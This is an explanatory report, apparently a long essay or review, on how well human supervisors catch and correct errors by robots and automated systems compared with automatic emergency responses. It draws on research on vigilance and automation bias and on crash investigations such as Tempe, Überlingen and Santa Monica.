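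Approval would slow the robot much less if each one covered a longer stretch of motion. With 10 seconds of motion per approval, the same wait would add only 20% to the time, but the person would have to approve a step of the task instead of an exact path. For Perseverance's longer drive on Mars, a 40-minute round-trip signal delay would add only about a quarter to the driving time, though the engineers' checks took further time.

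### Making the person faster

Some of the delay is avoidable. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took control 1.41 seconds sooner on average when an alert used sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal, although this result rests on five or fewer studies. Predictive displays can also help by showing a remote operator where the robot will probably be when the command arrives.

MIT CSAIL's *Supervising Robots with Muscle and Brain Signals* describes an attempt to detect a person's objection directly from the brain. A robot chose one of several targets for a mock drilling task while a person watched. Software monitored the person's brain activity for an error-related potential, a signal the brain produces unconsciously when someone sees a mistake. If the software detected one, the robot stopped. The person then selected the right target by gesturing left or right, which the software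 recognised from muscle signals.

Seven people tried the system without first training it on their own signals. The robot chose correctly about 70% of the time without supervision and more than 97% of the time with it, according to MIT's 2018 announcement. MIT had reported that the software in an earlier version, which used only brain signals, took 10 to 30 milliseconds to classify a signal.

That figure leaves out the time the brain takes to see the mistake and produce the signal, typically a few tenths of a second. The method mainly saves the time it takes to move a hand, which Woods and colleagues' results suggest is only about a tenth of a second for someone with a finger already on a button. It saves more if the person would otherwise have to reach for a control.

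In the experiment, the robot's choice also became visible at a clear moment. The software relies on that moment because it checks for the error signal at a fixed time afterwards. An arm that gradually drifts off course provides no such moment, so the method would be harder to use with a policy that moves continuously.

### Decisions that reach a person too late

Military writers have long argued that the problem goes beyond reaction times. In 2001, the military analyst Thomas Adams predicted in the US Army journal *Parameters* that weapons would become too fast, too small and too numerous for people to direct. According to OODA Loop's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI*, the former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig warned in 2018 that by the time a decision reaches the human operator, it is probably too late. Danzig was less worried about a hostile machine than about ordinary human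 and machine errors that make each other worse. He concluded that designers need to build in safeguards from the start.

Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, discuss hypersonic weapons, which leave commanders very little time. They still prefer systems that require a person's active consent to systems in which the person only steps in when something looks wrong, because having to consent keeps people engaged and makes them less likely to trust the machine blindly. They make an exception when almost no time is left, but warn that automation can fail suddenly and set off a chain of further failures.

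The argument from speed is convincing when something outside the robot sets the deadline, such as an incoming missile or a child running into the road. But many of a robot's decisions are not urgent, or are urgent only because the robot is moving. If a kitchen robot doesn't know which bowl to put in the microwave, it can stop and ask, and a slow answer only delays the task. Danzig's warning therefore counts mainly against relying on takeover, and much less against requiring a robot that can wait to get approval.

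The robot can wait only if something recognises that it should stop. When the policy is wrong but has high confidence, and the runtime monitor raises no alarm, only a person who is watching can step in, and they have to react in time.

### When a robot cannot simply stop

Stopping is safe only if the robot can stay where it is without endangering anyone until help arrives. A car stopped in a fast lane or on a railway crossing cannot. A fixed-wing drone has to keep moving to stay in the air. A humanoid robot needs constant small corrections to stay upright, so it may fall on someone if a stop button cuts its power.

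The right response is less obvious when an arm has trapped someone's hand. If the software freezes the arm's target position, the servo may keep pressing towards it. The arm has to release the hand, but backing away in the wrong direction could make the injury worse. A person who can see the hand may be better able than a fixed program to work out what to do, even if it takes them a few seconds.

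For vehicles, the usual solution is a "minimal risk condition", which typically means pulling over to the side of the road. The software has to be able to do this alone, because the connection may have failed. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objects that this assumes the vehicle can get off the road without advice. That assumption is least certain when the vehicle has requested help because its software cannot interpret the road ahead.

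## How good human judgement is when it arrives

Reacting in time helps only if the person then does better than the robot would have. Decades of research on aircraft and factory automation suggest that supervising a machine makes this harder, because people who mostly watch become less attentive and get out of practice.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in equal steps and report the rare double steps. They missed more of them as the session went on. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cites Mackworth's work for the claim that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She concludes that an automatic alarm has to monitor for unlikely faults. But somebody has to notice when the alarm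 itself fails, and operators will not check it carefully if it has worked for a long time. Making them keep a written log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes an accident of this kind. In 1987, the crew of an airliner in Detroit relied on a system to warn them if the wing flaps were in the wrong position for take-off. The system failed, the crew did not check the flaps themselves, and the plane crashed, killing all but one person on board.

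In *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, Gawron (2019) reviews an experiment in which 40 students watched an automated system for failures while doing two other tasks by hand, in two 40-minute sessions. Students whose questionnaire answers showed a stronger tendency to trust automation did worse at monitoring the system.

The half-hour limit applies to displays where almost nothing happens. A robot that needs help every few minutes gives its supervisor a reason to keep watching, and some practice. As robots improve and need help less often, the limit becomes more relevant.

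### Losing track of what the machine is doing

A supervisor who notices a failure still has to understand it. Psychologists call this understanding "situation awareness", which includes noticing what is happening, knowing what it means and predicting what comes next. People who hand a task to a machine tend to lose some of this awareness and then perform worse when they have to take the task back, which is called the out-of-the-loop problem.

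In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how well people take over when automation fails. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules, and then made the program fail. Lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended largely on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris think the most likely cause of the loss was the change from actively working out the answer to passively following the program's work.

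Awareness also takes time to rebuild. Bainbridge reports that operators of manually controlled plants may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. Someone who must take over at once has to act on very little information. Skills fade without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent months monitoring may overcorrect like a beginner. Takeovers usually happen because something has gone wrong, which is when the task needs more skill than usual.

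Automation can also hide a developing fault. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine so well that the pilot did not notice the problem. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

One remedy is to automate only part of the task. Kaber and Endsley had 30 students remove coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached the centre. The students worked at ten levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. They removed the most boxes when they chose the strategy themselves and the computer helped carry it out, and fewer when the computer also helped devise the strategy. But the most boxes reached the centre under fully manual control, so the students did need some help.

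A person who chooses the steps of a household task while a vision-language-action model produces the motions is in a similar position to the most successful students in the computer game. But a ten-minute game is weak evidence about robots, and *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* reports somewhat mixed results from the few systematic studies on the degree of automation.

### Accepting the machine's answer

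A presentation published by the US National Academies distinguishes between two mistakes, complacency and automation bias. In complacency, people stop looking at the process and miss a failure. In automation bias, they follow the machine's advice without looking at the data behind it.

Gawron describes experiments by Victor Riley that measured how readily people rely on an unreliable aid. Students had to classify characters as letters or numbers while keeping a marker on a target. They could leave the classification to a program that was right either 50% or 90% of the time. Only 35% of the students used it under normal conditions and 50% under a high workload, but use did not drop after the program failed. In a follow-up with pilots, a third overrelied on the automation and kept using it the whole time it was failing.

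People who check a machine's answer may not check it independently. Endsley (2023) argues in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* that people tend to start from the machine's recommendation and then look for information that supports or contradicts it. A judgement formed this way is a weaker check on the machine than one formed before the person sees the recommendation.

People misjudge how much they know. Endsley cites a review of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their own situation awareness corresponded very poorly to objective measures. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46% believed that Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% said they had become more complacent. Both could be true, because a driver who doesn't have to steer can look around more at some moments and pay less attention at others. Retraining a robot's neural network can also change how the robot behaves, so a supervisor's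 knowledge of its weak points can become outdated.

### The fatal crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving, and a safety driver was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the final seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

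| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not yet detected the woman | Looked down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detected her by radar and classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Still looking down |
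| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's path, and planned to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and held back the brakes | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still held back the brakes | Looked up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switched off when the driver took over | Began to steer |

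The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour (63 km/h) when it hit the pedestrian. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It also could not predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk.

Uber's design depended on the driver in an emergency. After detecting one, the software held back hard braking for one second, because false alarms could have caused violent manoeuvres, and it did not alert the driver during that second. It would then brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to reduce the impact.

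The driver's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving, the driver looked down towards the bottom of the centre console 34% of the time, and looked there 23 times in the last three minutes or so. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding, more than the 1.5 seconds drivers typically need to brake after a surprise.

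The NTSB calls this kind of distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and notes that people are worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails. The decline Mackworth found is a less likely explanation, because the driver had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road more than 23 minutes before the crash. The driver also had experience, having completed three weeks of training, travelled this route 73 times with the software in control, and received an award for good performance.

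Uber had also removed other protections. About five months before the crash, it had cut the operators in each car from two to one, and its supervisors rarely reviewed the videos of operators at work. It had switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

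### When attentive people correct a robot

The driver in Tempe was not watching, so the crash reveals little about how good people's decisions are when they are watching. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Q-OIL*. Eight people who were used to steering robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks, for a total of 24 training runs. They watched two camera views and could take control with a 3D mouse.

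To judge the corrections, Teegavarapu and colleagues first trained a separate reference network for each task by trial and error. The network estimates a value *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in situation *s*. The only reward comes from completing the task, and every step of delay reduces it by a factor γ slightly below 1. The value therefore depends on *n*, the number of steps still needed to finish after that action:

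$$Q^{*}(s,a)\propto\gamma^{\,n(s,a)}$$

Teegavarapu and colleagues counted a person's action as better than the robot's if it had a higher value, which means a quicker finish. The least successful participant chose a better action in 51.8% of corrections, and the most successful did so in 69.9%. Someone guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

Another measure divides the number of steps needed after the person's action by the number needed after the best action. The average ratio was 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for demonstrations in which people did the whole task themselves. If the best action would leave 20 steps, a ratio of 3.16 means about 63 steps remain, and a ratio of 1.91 means about 38. People were better at doing the task from the start than at correcting a robot partway through.

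A third measure covers the whole takeover. If it begins in situation *s*_t and lasts *k* steps, its progress score is

$$\frac{1}{k}\log_{\gamma}\frac{V^{*}(s_t)}{V^{*}(s_{t+k})}$$

where *V*\* is the value of a situation if the best actions follow. The score is 1 if every step brings the robot one step closer to finishing, and negative if the robot ends up further away than it started. It was below 1 in 83.0% of takeovers and below zero in 30.1%.

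These results may somewhat underrate people's judgement. The reference network can be wrong, and it favours the solution it learned. If it learned to grasp an object from the right, it may give a low value to a good grasp from the left. On the other hand, the robots were still learning, so the participants were competing against policies that made many mistakes.

When people took over, the reference network rated the robot's current action about as highly as at other times, but progress had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps. A simple model based on stalled progress identified 61% of the moments when people intervened, compared with 45% for a model based on the quality of the current action. But only 17.5% of the moments the stalled-progress model flagged were real interventions, so it leaves much of people's behaviour unexplained. The participants' job was to step in when the robot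 was failing or making too little progress, which may partly explain the pattern.

Operators who wait for the robot to stall before they intervene can be too late, because the recoverability horizon, the point after which a rescue is no longer possible, often comes long before the failure is obvious. Waiting is understandable, since a single odd movement may mean nothing.

### A wrong answer to a simple question

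A robot that stops and asks for help removes most of the time pressure, but the person can still be wrong. The NTSB's preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describe one such error in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026.

A school bus had stopped to pick up children, its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped, as Texas law requires, and was the first vehicle to do so. The car then sent a remote assistance agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, without hitting anyone.

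The agent was in Novi, Michigan, and was not one of Waymo's overseas staff. Latency probably doesn't explain the error either, because the bus was standing still. The weather was clear and it was daylight. The NTSB has not determined why the agent gave the wrong answer.

In this case the software had already chosen the safe action, and the human answer overrode it. The car should have waited until the bus moved on. This does not show that the software was reliable around school buses in general, since Waymo had issued a recall in December 2025 after similar incidents. The drivers of five ordinary passenger vehicles also passed the stopped bus, four of them before the Waymo car did.

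### When a person improves the result

Whether human correction helps depends on how often the robot is wrong as well as how good the person is. Suppose the robot makes the wrong choice in a share *p* of cases. The person corrects a share *d* of these errors, but also replaces a share *f* of the robot's right choices with wrong ones. The remaining error rate is

$$p(1-d)+(1-p)f$$

This is lower than *p* only if

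$$f<\frac{p\,d}{1-p}$$

Suppose a supervisor corrects 60% of a robot's errors but also turns 2% of its right choices into wrong ones. This supervisor would cut a 10% error rate to 5.8% but raise a 1% error rate to about 2.4%. The calculation treats all errors as equally serious, so a supervisor who prevents rare but deadly mistakes could still be worth having.

The robot in the MIT experiment with brain and muscle signals made enough mistakes that human correction could help a lot. A robot that asks for help only when it is uncertain can create similar conditions, because it is wrong more often in the cases it refers to a person. For example, the simulated arm trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded more often when it could call for help.

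People also improve accuracy when they have information the machine lacks. Only the person giving an instruction can know which bowl they mean, and the engineers who checked the Mars rover's route had pictures that the AI model didn't. A remote agent who looks at the same camera images as the software can help only by interpreting them better.

Even imperfect corrections can be useful for training. Teegavarapu and colleagues designed their learning method, also called Q-OIL, to treat a correction as a hint about what to try instead of an example to copy. The method adds a bonus *b* to the reward for every step that a person controls. The target value for such a step is

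$$r+b+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

where *r* is the ordinary reward and *Q*_task is the estimated value of the next action *a*′ in the next situation *s*′. A separate network learns *Q*_task without any bonus. Otherwise the bonus would also raise the value of the steps just before a takeover, and the robot would learn to repeat the behaviour that made the person intervene.

As people intervene less often, the bonus affects less of the training data, so the robot can eventually perform better than the people correcting it. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested this on a two-armed robot with a pretrained vision-language-action model. After training, the robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 attempts. A comparable method that imitated the corrections and had no bonus never succeeded. When the task was pouring coffee beans, the first method succeeded 70% of the time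 and the second 30%, but each had only 10 attempts.

### What training, workload and design can change

The effort of correcting a robot affects how people use it. In *The Impacts of Unreliable Autonomy in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lin, Unni Krishnan and Li, 2023), 13 people used a remote robot arm to sort objects. When the automation was reliable, they performed best and had the lowest workload when they only supervised, but they were also least engaged. The experimenters then introduced one to three errors into each series of six actions. More frequent errors made performance worse and the work harder. But people did not necessarily switch to manual control, and they were more willing to use the automation when its errors took little effort to correct.

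Bainbridge recommends letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift to maintain their skills. Where that is impractical, they need a simulator. A simple one can teach the basic behaviour of the process, but people can learn fast, accurate reactions only on a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training should also teach general strategies for solving problems. Bainbridge points out that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get little practice on the job.

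Better displays can help too, for example by showing the intended value beside the actual one. Bainbridge also wants automatic systems to fail obviously instead of getting gradually worse. But operators may ignore a display that almost never shows a problem. Bainbridge thinks it would be a mistake to cause artificial failures to keep them alert, because they would stop trusting the system. After an earlier fatal crash, the NTSB recommended that carmakers detect whether drivers are paying attention and alert them if they are not.

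More help from a computer can make operators perform worse. Bainbridge cites a study in which this happened because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer was extra work.

Bainbridge considers it reasonable to let a person diagnose a fault and shut the process down by hand if the fault develops over several minutes. A fault that becomes dangerous within a few seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge says they should not build the plant.

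## Automatic emergency responses compared with human ones

Bainbridge advises leaving fast-moving faults to an automatic response but doesn't specify how good that response has to be. A response prevents harm only if it is both right and in time. People often choose the right response too late, while programs nearly always respond in time but may misclassify the situation or act when nothing is wrong.

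### Being right and being in time

If accuracy and speed are unrelated, a person who would choose the right response to 98% of hazards but acts in time for only 40% of them would prevent 0.98 × 0.40 = 39% of the accidents. A program that always acts in time and chooses the right response to 90% of hazards would prevent 90%. Even perfect judgement would raise the person's figure only to 40%. To match the program, the person would have to act in time for 92% of hazards. That may be realistic for a fault that develops over several minutes, but not for a child who runs into the road.

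The comparison changes once it includes false activations, in which the program acts although there is no hazard. Let *h* be the share of situations that are hazardous, *r* the share of hazards that get the right response, and *t* the share that get it in time. Let *f* be the share of harmless situations that set off a response anyway, and *k* the harm from one false activation, as a fraction of the harm from one accident. The expected harm per situation, measured in accidents, is

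$$h\,(1-r\,t)+(1-h)\,f\,k$$

Suppose 100 out of a million situations are hazardous. The program prevents 90 accidents and the person 39, a difference of 51. If the program also reacts to one harmless situation in 1,000, and the person never does, it produces about 1,000 false activations. The program is still better if each false activation does less than 51/1,000, or about 5%, of the harm of an accident. Brief braking on an empty road is well below that limit, but a missile fired at a friendly aircraft is far above it.

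If only 10 of the million situations are hazardous, the limit falls to 0.5%. The same program can therefore be better than a person in one place and worse in another where hazards are rarer.

People and programs can also work together. If their failures are unrelated, both fail to stop a hazard in about 6% of cases (0.61 × 0.10), so together they prevent the other 94%. Most of the evidence from cars and aircraft concerns such combinations.

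### Automatic braking in ordinary cars

Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when the car is about to hit something ahead. The largest US study of its effect on injuries is *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), by PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US government. PARTS combined equipment records for 98 million cars from model years 2015 to 2023 with police crash reports from 16 states.

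Nobody knew how far each of these cars had driven, so PARTS compared two kinds of crash. Automatic braking should make a car less likely to run into the car ahead, but should not affect how often other drivers run into it from behind. The number of times cars were struck from behind therefore serves as a measure of how much they were on the road. With *S* for the number of cars that struck the one ahead and *R* for the number struck from behind, the basic estimate of the reduction is

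$$E=1-\frac{S_{\text{with}}/R_{\text{with}}}{S_{\text{without}}/R_{\text{without}}}$$

If cars without automatic braking strike another car 100 times for every 100 times they are struck, and cars with it do so 51 times, the reduction is 49%. PARTS also adjusted for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit.

Cars with automatic braking had 49.1% fewer front-to-rear crashes than cars without it. The reduction was 55.3% for crashes with moderate or worse injuries and 41.8% for those with serious or fatal ones. The overall reduction rose from 45.5% for model years 2015–2017 to 51.6% for 2021–2023.

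The crash-based method would exaggerate the benefit if automatic braking caused more cars to be hit from behind, because *R* would then rise for the cars that have it. Any such bias is probably small. *PARTS*, a summary by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, gives a 48% reduction using this method and 50% using a separate analysis based on the cars' actual mileage.

A human was driving every car, so these results do not compare a program with a person. All the cars with automatic braking also had a collision warning, so some of the benefit may come from drivers who braked sooner. But PARTS knew only which cars had the equipment, not whether it was switched on, so automatic braking that is switched on may prevent more crashes than the estimates suggest.

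Automatic emergency braking for people reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and others outside a vehicle by only 8.5%. These crashes are probably harder to prevent because a pedestrian is smaller than a car, can change direction instantly, and may come into view only a second before impact. An automatic response that works well for one kind of hazard can be much less effective for another.

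### Pulling a fighter jet away from the ground

Military pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, concentrating on a target, or unconscious after a tight turn. Such crashes cause 26% of F-16 fighter losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), produced for the US Air Force. Air Force Magazine reports that six earlier systems that warned the pilot had not changed the accident rate, and that pilots ignored early warnings or switched them off.

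A warning has to come early because the pilot needs time to react. An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second loses about 190 metres of height during a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, so the warning must sound at least that far above the point where the pull-up has to begin. Fighter pilots regularly dive that low on purpose, so many warnings come when they are fully in control.

In 2014 the Air Force began installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which flies the pull-up itself. The system locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map, projects its path, and compares that path with the ground below. If a crash is imminent, it recovers the aircraft and then returns control to the pilot (Niedober, 2014). Because it needs no human reaction time, it can wait until only a maximum-effort pull-up would still clear the ground by a set margin. A pilot who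 is awake and aware would normally have pulled up by then, so the system's speed also makes it less likely to intervene unnecessarily.

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* explains that the system's developers gave avoiding unnecessary activations a higher priority than saving the aircraft. This makes sense if pilots would otherwise turn the system off.

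In testing, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) made 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, and estimates that it can prevent 98% of ground collisions. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The laboratory and Lockheed Martin both helped develop the system, and counting a save requires judging what the pilot would otherwise have done. Still, a pilot who was unconscious in a dive could not have responded to a warning.

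### Conflicting instructions over Überlingen

Airliners use a system called TCAS to avoid collisions. It exchanges signals with nearby aircraft, and if two aircraft are on course to collide, it tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. TCAS automates this decision, but the pilots normally fly the manoeuvre themselves.

On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller, working alone at two screens, noticed the danger late. About 43 seconds before the collision, the controller told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told them to climb and told the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

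The controller did not know which instructions the crews were receiving from TCAS. TCAS had coordinated the two manoeuvres, so the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed its instructions. German investigators found that the rules did not state clearly enough which instruction had priority. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller's instructions conflict with it.

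However, TCAS also failed to adapt when one crew did the opposite of what it advised. Engineers later improved its ability to reverse an instruction in such a case. A robot with both a human supervisor and an automatic emergency response can have the same problem. If the arm backs away to the left while the supervisor pulls it to the right, the combined result can be bad even though each response is reasonable, so the robot's designers have to decide beforehand which command takes priority.

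### Driverless cars compared with human drivers

Waymo's robotaxis provide the most evidence on machines that handle emergencies without a driver. By June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) with nobody at the wheel, according to Waymo. The company compares their crashes with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for crashes with any injury, because people do not report all of them to the police.

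| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in the vehicle being counted | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo does not compare deaths separately because its cars have not yet driven far enough for a statistically reliable result.

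Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published the newest peer-reviewed comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. According to Waymo's summary, its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists.

Independent researchers also found a large difference, though a smaller one. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), from an institute funded by insurers, used crash reports that companies must file with the US government. These reports include very minor contacts, so the researchers read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. By this standard, driverless Waymo cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers from 2021 to 2024. They ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often,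 and other vehicles ran into them from behind 40% less often. The 40% figure suggests that the cars' braking does not simply shift crashes to the drivers behind them.

Empty driverless cars complicate comparisons of injuries because they have no occupants to hurt. Jang (2026) found in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that 52.1% of the driverless cars in crashes were empty. Among relatively severe crashes, 28% of those with a driverless car injured someone, compared with 66% of those with a human-driven one. The driverless figure rose to 44% when Jang counted only occupied cars, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. These figures describe how severe crashes are, not how often they happen. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an opened airbag have fallen about as much as injuries.

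The human average also includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles those drivers travel. An insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo compared Waymo's cars with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which tend to have better safety equipment. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries than these newer cars. They had 88% and 92% fewer than human-driven cars overall.

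None of these figures isolates the speed of an emergency response. A car that keeps to the speed limit and has no drunk driver gets into fewer emergencies. Jang found that single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, and fast reactions to other road users cannot be the main reason. The driverless cars can also get advice from remote staff, so the results measure the whole service rather than the software alone.

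### The child in Santa Monica

One collision illustrates the difference between reacting quickly and being careful beforehand. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was driving at 17 mph (27 km/h) through a school zone in Santa Monica, California. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 12 metres before the site of the collision. A nine-year-old got out of a car queuing in the opposite lane and ran into the road from behind a large SUV. The Waymo car braked but hit the child, who reported minor injuries.

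Waymo reports in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car had slowed to less than 6 miles per hour before the impact. Using its own computer model, the company estimates that the impact speed would have been about 14 miles per hour with a fully attentive human driver. An impact at 14 miles per hour has more than five times the energy of one at 6. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

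The comparison assumes that the human would also have been driving at 17 miles per hour. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of driverless cars, rejects that kind of assumption. He argues that a careful driver also responds to the surroundings, so a crash that is impossible to avoid at the last moment may have been avoidable earlier. The engineering professor Missy Cummings makes a similar objection in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026). According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), other children, double-parked cars and a crossing guard were nearby. The regulator is investigating whether the car was cautious enough.

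A small difference in speed would have mattered a great deal. If a car brakes equally hard from the same point, its speed at the child depends on its initial speed *v* as follows, in miles per hour:

$$v_{\text{impact}}=\sqrt{v^{2}-(17^{2}-6^{2})}$$

This is zero if *v* is just under 16, so the Waymo car would have stopped in time if it had been going a little over 1 mile per hour slower. If both brake at 7 metres per second squared, Waymo's figures imply that the modelled human starts braking about 0.3 seconds after the car. Assuming that the car takes 0.1 to 0.3 seconds to start braking, the human would have stopped in time from 12 or 13 miles per hour, so slowing down by 4 or 5 miles per hour beforehand would have made up for the slower reaction.

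Waymo has since introduced a model, ReD, that can represent such caution. According to Waymo (2026), its older model mainly predicts when a driver reacts, while ReD can also simulate a driver who anticipates a risk. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) presents the research behind ReD. Four of the paper's seven authors work at Waymo. Running ReD on the Santa Monica collision would test Koopman's objection more directly than the figure of 14 miles per hour does.

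### When the automatic response does the harm

The Patriot is an American air defence system that detects and shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen. In April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy fighter and killed its pilot.

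A British military inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the software's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, and that the jet's identification signal was probably not working. The crew that fired had learned to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. Human approval of the shot added little protection, which is an example of automation bias.

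The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later counted about 41,000 friendly flights and nine enemy ballistic missile attacks during the campaign. A system that correctly held fire on 99.9% of friendly flights would still have fired at about 41 of them, more than four for every missile attack.

A driverless car made a different kind of mistake in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but still ran her over, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as an impact from the side and made the car pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. This probably injured her further, as Teoh and colleagues note. A driverless car usually makes itself safe by pulling over, but this one should have stayed where it was. A human driver who had seen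 her go under the car would have had good reason not to move it.

False braking is usually less harmful but affects many more people. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into sudden braking by Tesla cars that were using driver assistance. It had received 354 complaints in nine months, from a fleet of an estimated 416,000 cars. Complaints do not measure how often false braking happens, since most drivers will not report a single harmless jolt. The same jolt is more dangerous when a truck is close behind. Designers who try too hard to prevent false braking can make the car brake too late or not at all. Uber's software in Tempe delayed braking for a second, partly to avoid false braking.

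Simple programs can also kill people when a sensor fails. The Boeing 737 MAX had a program that pushed the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, the sensor indicated this wrongly, and the program repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

Sometimes a person prevents harm by not responding at once. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted that a real attack would begin with so few, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch, so he reported the warning as a false alarm. The system had registered sunlight reflected by clouds as missile launches. It is unclear whether a different report would have led to a Soviet launch,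 because the decision lay with Petrov's superiors.

Petrov had advantages that a robot's supervisor often lacks. Missiles take many minutes to cross between continents, so he could wait for more information. He also had knowledge of how wars start that was not in the satellite data. Because a mistaken response could kill millions, even a very small chance of error was a reason to wait.

### Simple rules and neural networks

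Most of the best results for automatic responses come from systems that decide by fixed rules. The table shows what determines the response in each case.

| System | What determines the response | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Projected path compared with a terrain map | Pull up |
| TCAS | Fixed rules about the other aircraft's distance, height and closing speed | Tell the crew to climb or descend |
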